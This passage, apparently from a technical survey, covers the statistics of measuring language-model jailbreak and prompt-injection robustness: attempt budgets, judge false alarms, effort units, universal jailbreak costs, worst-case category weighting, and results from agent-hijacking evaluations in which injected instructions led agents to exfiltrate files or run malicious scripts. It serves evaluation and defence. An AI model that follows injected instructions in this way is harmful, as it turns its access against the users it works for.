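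The baseline needs the same number of attempts as the attack. A study of 17 attack methods allowed each method about 50 attempts per prompt but sent the unmodified prompts only once, which gave a baseline success rate of 31% for Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified prompts 50 times each, using a setting that made the answers very random, and the rate rose to 83%. The best of the 17 methods reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the methods' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

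Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. On the model Vicuna, one method succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one answer per request, and another succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When they allowed both methods up to five answers, the first rose to 66% and the second fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the second method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole drop. Methods given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of resources.

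The validity of a test depends partly on its prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. Complying would clearly have broken the rules for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Rates for different categories of request are also hard to compare, because the prompts in one category may be harder than those in another.

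It also depends on the judge. If a judge recognizes a share t of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, a true success rate a appears on average as

ta + f(1 − a).

Suppose the true attack success rate is 50% for two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the judge counts a share t of real successes and a share f of failures as successes, and t is 0.9 and f is 0.3 for one model, its measured rate is 60%. If t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the other, its measured rate is 46%. The models are equally safe, and the difference comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published case in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

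### Judge errors over many attempts

More attempts on a prompt make a judge more likely to mark it as broken by mistake, because one false alarm is enough. If the errors are independent, the judge marks a prompt on which every attempt fails as broken with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false-alarm rate per attempt and N is the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a false-alarm rate of 1% would mark about 39.5% of such prompts as broken after 50 attempts. Missed successes don't build up in the same way, because later attempts on an easy prompt soon produce another success that the judge can detect.

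If this judge recognizes every real success, model A's measured rate at 100 attempts is 67% instead of 10%, and model B's is 87% instead of 63%, so the gap between them shrinks from 53 percentage points to 20. No attempt succeeds on nine tenths of A's prompts, but the judge would mark most of those prompts as broken. Real errors may accumulate more slowly, because a judge can make the same mistake about every similar answer or about none of them.

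Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2. With one answer per request, none of three judges reported a success. With 100 answers per request, the rates were

- 100% for a judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases,
- 80% for a trained classifier, and
- 50% for a language model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

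An informal manual check put the rate at about 42%, so more than half of the 100% was an artefact. Some of the answers the first judge counted were incoherent text without a refusal phrase. Repetition still exposed real failures that a single attempt had missed.

False alarms can also distort the growth curve. A judge that flags at least 1% of all answers gives every prompt a minimum chance of appearing broken, which produces the same kind of exponential decline that Halder and colleagues attribute to the model. In a blind check of answers from one Qwen model in Biroli's data, human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of a stricter judge's. Biroli therefore repeated the analysis twice, once with the stricter judge and once counting only answers that both judges had flagged. The exponent still rose with the stricter judge, and Biroli's model still extrapolated better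 than the Beta model in both repeats.

Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 prompts had no successful attempts. Biroli treats these as censored observations, meaning the data show only that breaking the prompt takes more attempts than the test allowed.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing a judge on the complete procedure, including the selection among many answers. A judge that is right about 99% of individual answers may still be wrong about a large share of prompts when each prompt has many answers.

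## How effort is counted, and attacks that work on many prompts

A cap or a shared budget is clear only if the evaluator says what it counts. A limit of 100 attempts per prompt, for example, treats all attempts as equal, although an attacker may copy one from a website and use an hour of computation to prepare another. The choice of unit alone can change which system looks safer. Suppose an attacker needs ten calls to break a prompt on system A and five on system B, but each call to B costs three times as much. System A looks safer if the budget counts calls, but B looks safer if it counts money, because breaking the prompt there costs 1.5 times as much.

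Evaluators have used at least five units.

| Unit | Constraint it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the target model | Rate limits and the risk of detection | All work done elsewhere |
| Calls to the attacker's own model | The cost of writing and revising prompts by machine | The size of that model, and attacks that don't use one |
| Computation | Hardware and energy | Human skill, and attacks prepared earlier |
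| Expert hours | Scarce skill | Computation, and differences between experts |
| Money | The attacker's overall means | Skill that is not for sale, and the risk of detection |

These units cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. For example, an attacker with many processors and a single account has plenty of computation but can make few calls.

### Calls to the target model

He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* that black-box tests should measure effort mainly in calls to the target model. Every black-box attack has to make these calls, providers restrict them, and anyone can count them even when the model's size is secret. Each separately generated answer counts as one call, even if several arrive in one batch. Calls to the attacker's own model are counted separately.

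One evaluation tested 11 published attacks on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, allowing each attack up to 100 calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second language model, broke 60.5% of the requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for BoN, which relies on repeated random sampling. Within 100 calls, BoN was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. That lead is only nine requests, which is close to what chance could produce, whereas TAP led by 34 at five calls. It is therefore safer to conclude that TAP's large early advantage disappears by 100 calls.

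The same data show that one attack is not enough to compare two target models, even with equal budgets. TAP broke 85% of the requests on GPT-4o and 22.5% on one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which makes the gpt-oss model look safer. GPT-4o looks safer under BoN, which broke 54.5% of the requests on it and 71% on the gpt-oss model. Neither model withstood ReNeLLM, the strongest of the 11 attacks, which broke 98.5% and 97%, respectively.

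ReNeLLM also needed the fewest target calls, an average of 3.9 per request over five models. A provider would therefore have about four chances to notice repeated suspicious requests. But ReNeLLM may call its attacker model many times before it sends anything to the target. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming needed more target calls but far fewer attacker calls. Of the seven attacks that use a second model, none needed both the fewest target calls and the fewest attacker calls at every success rate that He and colleagues examined.

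Neither count includes the work of designing an attack in advance. For example, a single handwritten template broke 62% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B with one call per request and no calls to an attacker's model, but those figures leave out the work of inventing and testing the template.

### Computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 2NL operations. The total for each request includes the target model, any attacker's model and the judge, and counting stops once the attack succeeds. The paper then plots the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation per request.

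They tested ten models with three kinds of attack, allowing up to ten steps on each request. One comparison was between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version with extra safety training. The last two columns give the computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which the attacks succeeded on half of the requests.

| Attack | Broken in ten steps, original | Broken in ten steps, SafeRL | Computation for half, original | Computation for half, SafeRL |
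|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Prompts revised by a second model | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient search (white-box) | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

The safety training increased the computation needed for the first two attacks and greatly reduced it for the third. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL learned to resist prompts in natural language, whereas gradient search produces strings very unlike its training data. The two curves in the second row cross, so the original model is safer against an attacker with little computation and SafeRL is safer against one with more. SafeRL's protection also varied by topic. The template attack took about five times as much computation to succeed on half of the harassment requests as on half of the cybercrime requests.

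Later training did not always make models harder to attack either. Tulu 3 is an open model released at several stages of its training. Its failure rate under the template attack was 100% before any safety-relevant training, 50% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), 67% after training on preferences between answers, and 90% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The ten-step success rate is enough to rank these stages, and measuring computation adds only the size of the differences between them.

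Between Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the computation needed to break half of the requests rose 20-fold under gradient search and 2.8-fold under templates. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from more computation per step, not more steps, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and the computation for each step of gradient search grows nearly in proportion. The larger model did resist somewhat better, since the share of requests broken within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%.

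An attacker can avoid even that effort by searching on a small model and sending the resulting prompts to a larger one. Prompts optimized on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of the requests when sent to Qwen3-8B, and more search didn't raise that share much.

Whether computation limits an attacker also depends on the absolute amount required. The slowest runs took about ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. A 20-fold increase to three minutes will deter few attackers, if any. When an attacker uses a model through a provider's interface, the provider runs the model, so the attacker pays the listed price rather than the cost of the computation.

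### Discounting expensive successes

Instead of plotting success against effort, Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, combine the two in one number. Each request receives the score

max(0, S − c(K/N)²),

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, K is the number of calls to the target after the first, N is the largest number allowed, and c sets the penalty. The average over all requests is the cost-aware success rate. With their choice of c = 0.2, a success on the first call scores 1 and a success on the last possible call scores 0.8.

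Under this scoring, the success rate of a 250-step gradient attack on the model Vicuna fell from 54% to 45.3%. The rate for PAIR, with 20 steps, fell from 17% to 13.6% on Vicuna, from 31% to 24.8% on Mistral and from 60% to 48% on Zephyr. Every PAIR success counted as having used all 20 steps, so each new score is exactly 0.8 times the ordinary success rate and adds no information to it.

The scores also use a different N for each attack. A success on the last step loses a fifth of its value for both PAIR and the gradient attack, although the gradient attack takes over 12 times as many steps to reach that point. If N were 250 for both, PAIR's successes would lose only about 0.1% of their value.

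Discounting doesn't suit a safety claim well. Suppose system X answers all 100 harmful requests, but only at the last permitted call, while system Y answers 81 at the first call and never answers the other 19. The discounted score is 80% for X and 81% for Y, so X looks slightly safer. But an attacker who uses the full budget gets 100 harmful answers from X and 81 from Y, and an answer is no less harmful for having taken more calls. An attacker with one call per request gets none from X and 81 from Y. Reporting ASR@N at both budgets would show these differences, which the discounted score hides.

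Menon and Cheng justify the penalty by the risk of detection, since each further call gives the provider another opportunity to intervene. That is a good reason to count calls, but the penalty should then be based on the probability that the attacker is stopped. If the provider has a 1% chance of stopping the attacker at each call, an attack that needs 200 further calls gets through about 13% of the time, yet the formula gives any success at least 80% credit. The justification also doesn't apply to gradient search, which an attacker runs on a private copy of the model that the provider can't monitor. Menon and Cheng do want evaluators to report the ordinary success rate next to the discounted one, and they leave the effectiveness of detection for later tests.

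### Fixed and marginal cost

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives an extreme case of uncounted preparation, in which an attacker looks up ready-made jailbreaks in a table and the attack counts as zero computation. Any measure of effort, not just computation, is misleading if the evaluator counts only the effort the attacker puts into the current prompt.

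A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across many harmful requests to the same model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. The procedure must run automatically or be trivial for a person to carry out. Finding one may take a lot of effort, but applying it to another question takes almost none.

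Let F be the cost of developing the attack and m the cost of applying it to one prompt. Breaking k prompts then costs

F + mk.

If the attacker instead works on each of the k prompts separately, with effort c per prompt, the total effort is ck. The universal jailbreak takes less effort once k exceeds F/(c − m).

Suppose on system A, F is 420 minutes, m is 1 minute and c is 15 minutes. The two methods take the same time for 30 prompts. For one prompt, the universal jailbreak takes 421 minutes instead of 15. For 100 prompts, it takes 520 minutes instead of 1,500, or about five minutes each.

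A per-prompt cap can't represent this attack properly. With a cap of 12 minutes, the evaluator has to decide how to count the 420 minutes. If they count towards the first prompt, the attack is forbidden and A looks perfectly safe. If they count towards no prompt, each prompt takes a minute and A fails on all of them. Dividing the 420 minutes equally gives 5.2 minutes per prompt in a test with 100 prompts but 43 minutes in a test with ten, so A's result depends on the number of prompts in the test.

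A shared budget can include F, but then the effort needed to break one prompt depends on how many others the attacker wants to break. The rule of taking the easiest prompts first, and the comparison of sorted lists built on it, don't apply here because both assume that the effort for each prompt is separate and can be added up.

The number of broken prompts can also rise suddenly. The table below compares two systems on the same 100 prompts. System B takes 10 minutes to break on each prompt, and the attacker can't find a universal jailbreak for it.

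| Total budget | A, one prompt at a time | A, universal jailbreak | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 450 minutes | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| 520 minutes | 34 | 100 | 52 |

A is the safer system up to 450 minutes, at which point attackers have broken 30 prompts on A and 45 on B. After another 70 minutes, the counts are 100 on A and 52 on B. An evaluator who stopped at 400 minutes would have seen A fail at a steady rate of one prompt every 15 minutes and had no reason to expect the jump. Real attackers don't know F in advance either, and may search for 420 minutes without finding anything.

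A universal jailbreak can stop working once the provider discovers it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes tests that repeat the jailbreaks found in earlier periods, along with new automated searches. If the provider blocks each universal jailbreak after R prompts, the attacker has to spend F again, and the average time per prompt becomes F/R + m. For system A, that is 22 minutes when R is 20, which makes the prompt-by-prompt method faster again. When R is 60, it is 8 minutes. Quick repair can protect a system as well as a longer development time does, but a test that ends with the first universal jailbreak doesn't measure how quickly the provider makes repairs.

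Reuse can also spread between attackers. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everybody else pays only for finding and applying it.

### Measured costs of universal jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures this effort in expert time. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. To count, a jailbreak had to extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer biological misuse requests, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute describes this as a 40-fold increase.

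The two times measure different work. On the first system, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, so whoever discovered it had already done most of the work counted in F. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. The 40-fold figure is fair for an attacker who starts with what is public, but it could shrink as soon as someone published the second attack, even if the system didn't change. The institute also expects a novice to need far longer than its expert did.

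The seven hours also don't describe the whole system, because biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute often found it much easier to break the same model on others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works at the institute, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems from other providers.

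FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures an attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which an automated toolkit combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. On Grok 4.5, finding an attack that was universal in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding a universal attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one with this kind of search would cost more than $14,000.

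These prices are for an attacker who already has the toolkit and puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound for one search method, and a skilled person might succeed for less with another.

Developers search on a much larger scale. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at an assumed price of one dollar per hour, that is 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000. OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks it found to improve the model's safeguards. FAR.AI's later failure to find any in GPT-5.6 Sol may partly reflect that work, and is weak evidence that none remain.

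### From effort to an estimate of risk

Whether seven hours or $14,000 is a serious obstacle depends on who is attacking and what they would gain. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could turn such measurements into a claim about risk. They present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular use, for a hypothetical developer. The claim is that an AI assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm by helping novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

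The developer first assembles harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project. Members of a red team then try to get the assistant to answer them, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. For each member, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the total time spent evading safeguards. The developer separately measures the time a real attacker would lose to account bans and adds it to the total.

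This is a shared budget that includes the fixed effort of developing an attack. When a member develops a universal jailbreak, their curve stays flat for hours and then rises steeply, as the formula F + mk implies. The developer doesn't have to assign the hours of development to particular requests.

The second part, the uplift model, compares the harm expected with and without the assistant. Its two further inputs are the chance that a novice's project succeeds after a given amount of work and the time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards add the measured evasion time to the project, so fewer people finish it.

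A simplified version treats the project as certain to succeed after a fixed number of weeks. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Novices willing to spend that long | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 3% | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 20% | 17 points |
| Safeguards that take 15 weeks to evade, request by request | 25 | 4% | 1 point |
| The same safeguards, with a universal jailbreak found in 2 weeks | 12 | 15% | 12 points |

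The safeguards remove nearly all of the added risk in the third row but less than a third of it in the fourth, even though the red team's result on any single request could be the same in both.

The estimate depends partly on how much time novices are willing to spend, which is hard to observe. If 10% of novices, rather than 4%, would spend 25 weeks, the added risk in the third row rises from 1 point to 7, although the measured effort hasn't changed. Clymer and colleagues estimate such inputs partly by surveying experts. Their method also requires that the requests be representative and that the red team be more capable, on average, than the novices it stands in for.

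Extrapolation is another weak point, because the developer fits a smooth trend to the red team's curves. A trend fitted before anyone finds a universal jailbreak would miss the jump that system A shows between 450 and 520 minutes. In response, Clymer and colleagues have the developer continue testing after release and estimate how much risk would arise if the safeguards suddenly stopped working and the developer needed a month to repair them or restrict access. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might spend. These purchases address a cost that red-team hours can't measure, since an attacker who can buy a finished jailbreak pays its price instead of spending the effort F.

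## When the attacker chooses which inputs to attack

A shared budget lets the adversary put more effort into chosen inputs, but the evaluator still counts every test input once. Real attackers also choose what to send. Someone who wants help with fraud sends fraud requests, and the model's record on the other topics in the test doesn't affect how often they succeed.

Both kinds of concentration change the test distribution. An adversary who alters inputs moves weight from a picture or prompt to a modified version of it, as in the Wasserstein ball, while one who sends some inputs more often changes only their weights. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction between training methods that protect against altered examples and those that protect against reweighted ones. Reweighting can make failures already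 in the test set more common, but it can't create new ones.

### The average over the worst cases

Let Lᵢ be the loss on case i, such as 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary average gives each of n cases a weight of 1/n. Suppose the adversary may choose new weights, as long as no case becomes more than 1/α times as common as before. It wants to

maximize q₁L₁ + … + qₙLₙ, where every qᵢ is between 0 and 1/(αn) and q₁ + … + qₙ = 1.

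Multiplying every weight by αn turns this into Bertsimas and Sim's problem, with αn in place of Γ, so the adversary again fills the worst cases to their caps first. If αn is a whole number, the αn worst cases get equal weight, and the result is their average. This is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which Ho-Nguyen and Wright applied to break costs. For five prompts with failure probabilities of 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% and 0%, the ordinary average is 20%, and the average over the worst 40% of prompts is 45%.

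Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, interpret the cap on the weights as a minimum group size. Any group that makes up at least a share α of the test set corresponds to a permitted reweighting, so its average loss can't exceed the CVaR, even if the evaluator hasn't named the group in advance.

*Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Linear Optimization* (Bertsimas and Brown, 2009) derives the uncertainty set from the decision-maker's attitude to risk. It uses coherent risk measures, which are defined by a few consistency rules, including that the risk of a combination never exceeds the sum of its parts' separate risks. Every coherent risk measure, including CVaR, equals the worst expected loss over some set of reweightings.

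For an investor with 300 months of past returns, each reweighting of the months gives one weighted-average return for each asset. The uncertainty set contains every combination of returns that the permitted reweightings produce. When α is 5%, no month may have a weight above 1/15. A portfolio then avoids a loss everywhere in the set exactly when its average return over its own 15 worst months isn't negative.

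Bertsimas and colleagues also tried this tail set in the ten-asset comparison described earlier. On the original data it came close to the exact solution, but small random changes to the past returns made its results substantially worse. A set that depends on a few bad months is probably sensitive to errors in those months.

### Twenty failures in a thousand prompts

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, with 50 in each of 20 categories, and the system fails on 20 prompts, for an average failure rate of 2%. If all 20 failures are in one category, the system fails on 40% of the prompts in that category, and an attacker interested only in that topic faces a failure rate 20 times the average.

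Averaging the worst 5% of the individual results doesn't show this, because the 50 worst prompts include all 20 failures wherever they occurred. The average is always 20/50, or 40%. For any pass-or-fail result with failure rate r, the average over the worst share α is r/α, up to a maximum of 100%, so it adds no information beyond r.

Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad family of limits on reweighting. When the loss only counts errors, two classifiers rank the same under the worst reweighting as they do by ordinary error rate, unless both reach 100% error in the worst case and tie. To avoid this, they assume more structure, which rules out some reweightings. In a safety test, the structure can come from categories or from a separate failure probability for each prompt.

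| What lies behind the 20 failures | Average | Worst 5% of single results | Worst 5% by true probability | Worst category by true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 2% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| One prompt in each category always fails | 2% | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 20 prompts in one category always fail | 2% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An evaluator who runs each prompt once can't tell the first two rows apart. Repeating the prompts helps, but a few repeats still exaggerate the differences between prompts. If every prompt fails 2% of the time and the evaluator runs each one five times, the 5% of prompts with the highest observed failure rates average about 22%. A hierarchical model, such as the Beta model described earlier, reduces this error. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies such models to repeated runs of a single system and proposes them for measures beyond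 success over many attempts.

Li and colleagues propose a method that falls between using fixed categories and using single prompts. They fit a model on one part of the test data to predict the loss from chosen attributes, such as topic or length. On the other part, they average the predicted loss over the fraction α of inputs where it is highest, and correct for the fitted model's errors. When the attributes are very detailed, the result approaches the average loss on the worst individual prompts.

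They also look for the smallest group size at which the worst case is still acceptable. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 10%, the system in the third row is acceptable for every group that makes up at least a fifth of the prompts, and the system in the first row is acceptable for groups of any size.

In one of their experiments, four networks classified satellite images by land use, and the evaluators had only images from 2003 to 2013. One network had the lowest average cross-entropy, 2.44. Another, based on the image-and-text model CLIP, had 2.78 but did best on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network was more accurate than the first, both overall (56% against 51%) and in Africa (38% against 31%). However, it was already slightly more accurate on the older images (61% against 59%), so an evaluator who counted errors wouldn't have chosen the first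 network, even without looking at subpopulations.

Which language model is safer can also depend on what the attacker wants. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three in seven of ten categories, including economic crime, where attacks against it succeeded 13.52% of the time.

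An attacker with a good jailbreak may gain less from choosing the topic. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe answers to unmodified requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content. With jailbreaks, the range was only 14.78% to 22.66%. These rates are averages over many systems, though, and a single system may have a category that is much weaker than its others.

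### Hijacked agents

The increase from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, mentioned at the start, comes from an evaluation that CAISI published in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff used AgentDojo, a framework that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel, Slack and banking. Each scenario pairs a user's legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data.

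The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded on those remaining tasks 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

The 57% is an average over five very different malicious tasks. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email away the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The file theft rarely succeeded, but downloading and running a malicious script, which could enable many further attacks, often did. Repeating each attack 25 times also changed the rates for individual tasks considerably.

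In such an attack, the user chooses the legitimate task and the attacker chooses the malicious one. Averaging over legitimate tasks makes sense because the attacker can't control what the user is doing. Averaging over malicious tasks is harder to defend, because an agent's resistance to stealing files doesn't hold back an attacker who wants to run a script.

CAISI's later results cover more models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. CAISI then helped analyse a public competition run by Gray Swan and summarized it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

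*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports the full results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They could switch freely between scenarios and models, but the organizers hid the models' names. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing it in the agent's final answer. The success rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, so the scenarios and models that participants attacked more often count more toward it.

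Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly, at about 324 per scenario, and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios. The actual number was much lower, which suggests that the model's failures were concentrated in certain scenarios, although an uneven spread of attempts would also lower the number.

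Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and participants broke it in every scenario. Across all models, agents that call software tools were more vulnerable than agents that operate a graphical interface (4.8% versus 3.1%). The order was reversed for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.9% for tools and 16.2% for graphical interfaces) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.6% and 1.1%). An attacker who knew the target was one of these two models would therefore choose the graphical interface, while one who knew only the averages would choose tools.

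These models are no longer current. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The report lists CAISI under a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Weighting by harm

A task that attackers favour may matter little if success does little damage, so an evaluator can multiply each attack success rate by a harm score before adding up the results. Suppose attacks on system P succeed 90% of the time at sending a nearly harmless email and 5% of the time at stealing files, while the rates for system Q are 30% and 10%. P looks worse on the plain average, which is 47.5% for P and 20% for Q. If an email counts as 1 and a theft as h, the totals are 0.9 + 0.05h for P and 0.3 + 0.1h for Q, so Q is worse whenever a theft is more than 12 times as harmful as an email.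 People who disagree about the exact value of h may still agree that it is above 12.

This kind of reversal occurs in real data. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of models in Chinese, the illegal activities category has the lowest rate of unsafe answers, 18.27%, but the highest rate of violations that a reader could readily act on, 13.28%. An evaluator who counted all unsafe answers equally would rank this category as the least worrying.

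Harm scores also make the worst individual results more informative, because the loss can now take more than two values. Suppose two systems are tested on the same 1,000 prompts. The first has 200 failures with a harm of 1, for an average of 0.2, and the second has 20 failures with a harm of 9, for an average of 0.18. Over each system's worst 50 prompts, the averages are 1 and 3.6. The second system ranks worse on this measure because its harm comes from fewer, more serious failures.

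### Noise in small groups

Reporting the worst category can mislead because, with enough small categories, one of them will look bad by chance. In the example with 20 categories of 50 prompts, suppose every prompt has a true failure rate of 2%. The probability that at least one category has three or more failures, an observed rate of 6% or higher, is about 80%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that this is a general problem. In its simulations, every measure of the spread between groups was too high when calculated directly from observed rates.

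An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this selection. For three failures in 50, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 2.1% to 16.2%. It excludes the true rate of 2% because the evaluator picked the worst of 20 categories and treated it as the only one.

One reply is to demand stronger evidence when making many comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. For 20 categories and a total of 5%, each category gets 0.25%. If the normal failure rate is known to be 2%, a category then needs at least six failures in 50 to stand out. Twenty failures in one category is well above that threshold, so noise can't explain the 40%.

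Another option is to use data from all the groups when estimating each group's failure rate. *SureMap* (2024) describes the two extremes. Averaging each group separately is right on average but unreliable for small groups. A single average across all groups is more stable, but it is wrong for any group that differs. Many methods compromise by adding to each group m imaginary prompts that fail at the overall rate. With m = 50 and an overall rate of 2%, a group with three failures in 50 (6%) gets an estimate of 4%, which is closer to the truth. But a group with 20 failures in 50 (40%) gets an estimate of 21%, so a fixed amount of smoothing can hide about half of a real weakness. The value of m should depend on how much the groups appear to differ.

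Estimating a model's performance on very small groups requires additional methods. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the example of 5,000 patients, of whom 620 are women over 80 but only six are Hispanic women over 80. Its method uses regression to estimate performance on each group from features that groups share, and produces reliable estimates even for some groups with fewer than 25 observations.

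Noise can also make a bad group look safe. If a system fails on 40% of the prompts of a certain kind and the test contains six of them, the system has nearly a 5% chance of passing all six. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes such a group even harder to detect.

Evaluators of language models can write more prompts, so they can retest on new data, which medical researchers often can't do. They can use the first test only to find suspicious categories, then measure each of those again with a few hundred new prompts. The chance results that led to a category's selection don't affect the second measurement.

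## Estimating the adversary's limits from data

An evaluator usually sets the adversary's limit, such as 8 pixel steps or 100 attempts, by convention or judgement. A provider that keeps records of attacks could instead estimate the limit from those records. Robust optimization has several ways to build an uncertainty set from data. Most of them give a probability that the set will contain the next observation, or that a decision based on the set will still work for it. That probability rests on assumptions that may suit customer demand or travel times but are doubtful for an adversary.

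### A limit from 59 attackers

Suppose a provider knows how many hours each of 59 attackers spent on its system, and the most persistent one spent 41. Under a rule from *Learning-based Robust Optimization* (Hong, Huang and Lam, 2017), 41 hours is a valid limit with 95% coverage and 95% confidence. Coverage is the share of future attackers who will spend no more than the limit. The 59 recorded attackers may happen to be less persistent than most, and 95% confidence means there is at most a 5% chance that they are so unrepresentative that the limit covers less than 95% of attackers.

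The number 59 comes from a short calculation. Take the number of hours that 95% of all attackers stay below. One attacker picked at random stays below it with probability 0.95, and 59 independent ones all do so with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Otherwise at least one of them reaches it, and the highest value in the log is then high enough. If the limit may miss a share ε of attackers and the permitted risk of an unlucky log is δ, the log must satisfy (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means

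n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With both at 0.05, this gives 58.4, so the provider needs 59 attackers. Hong and colleagues list the minimum for other levels.

| Coverage | Confidence | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 14 |
| 90% | 95% | 29 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra observations, but the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of attackers the limit may leave out. This is a problem for safety, where rare attackers matter most. If 10,000 people attack a system in a year, a limit with 95% coverage may leave out 500 of them.

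With only 59 entries, the limit is the highest value in the log, so a single obsessive attacker can set it. A longer log lets the provider ignore some of the extremes and use the second-highest value with 93 entries, or the 39th-highest with 1,000. The rule also tends to be cautious when data are scarce. The highest of 59 values covers 98.3% of attackers on average, and coverage gets close to 95% only as the log grows.

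### Learning the shape, then setting the size

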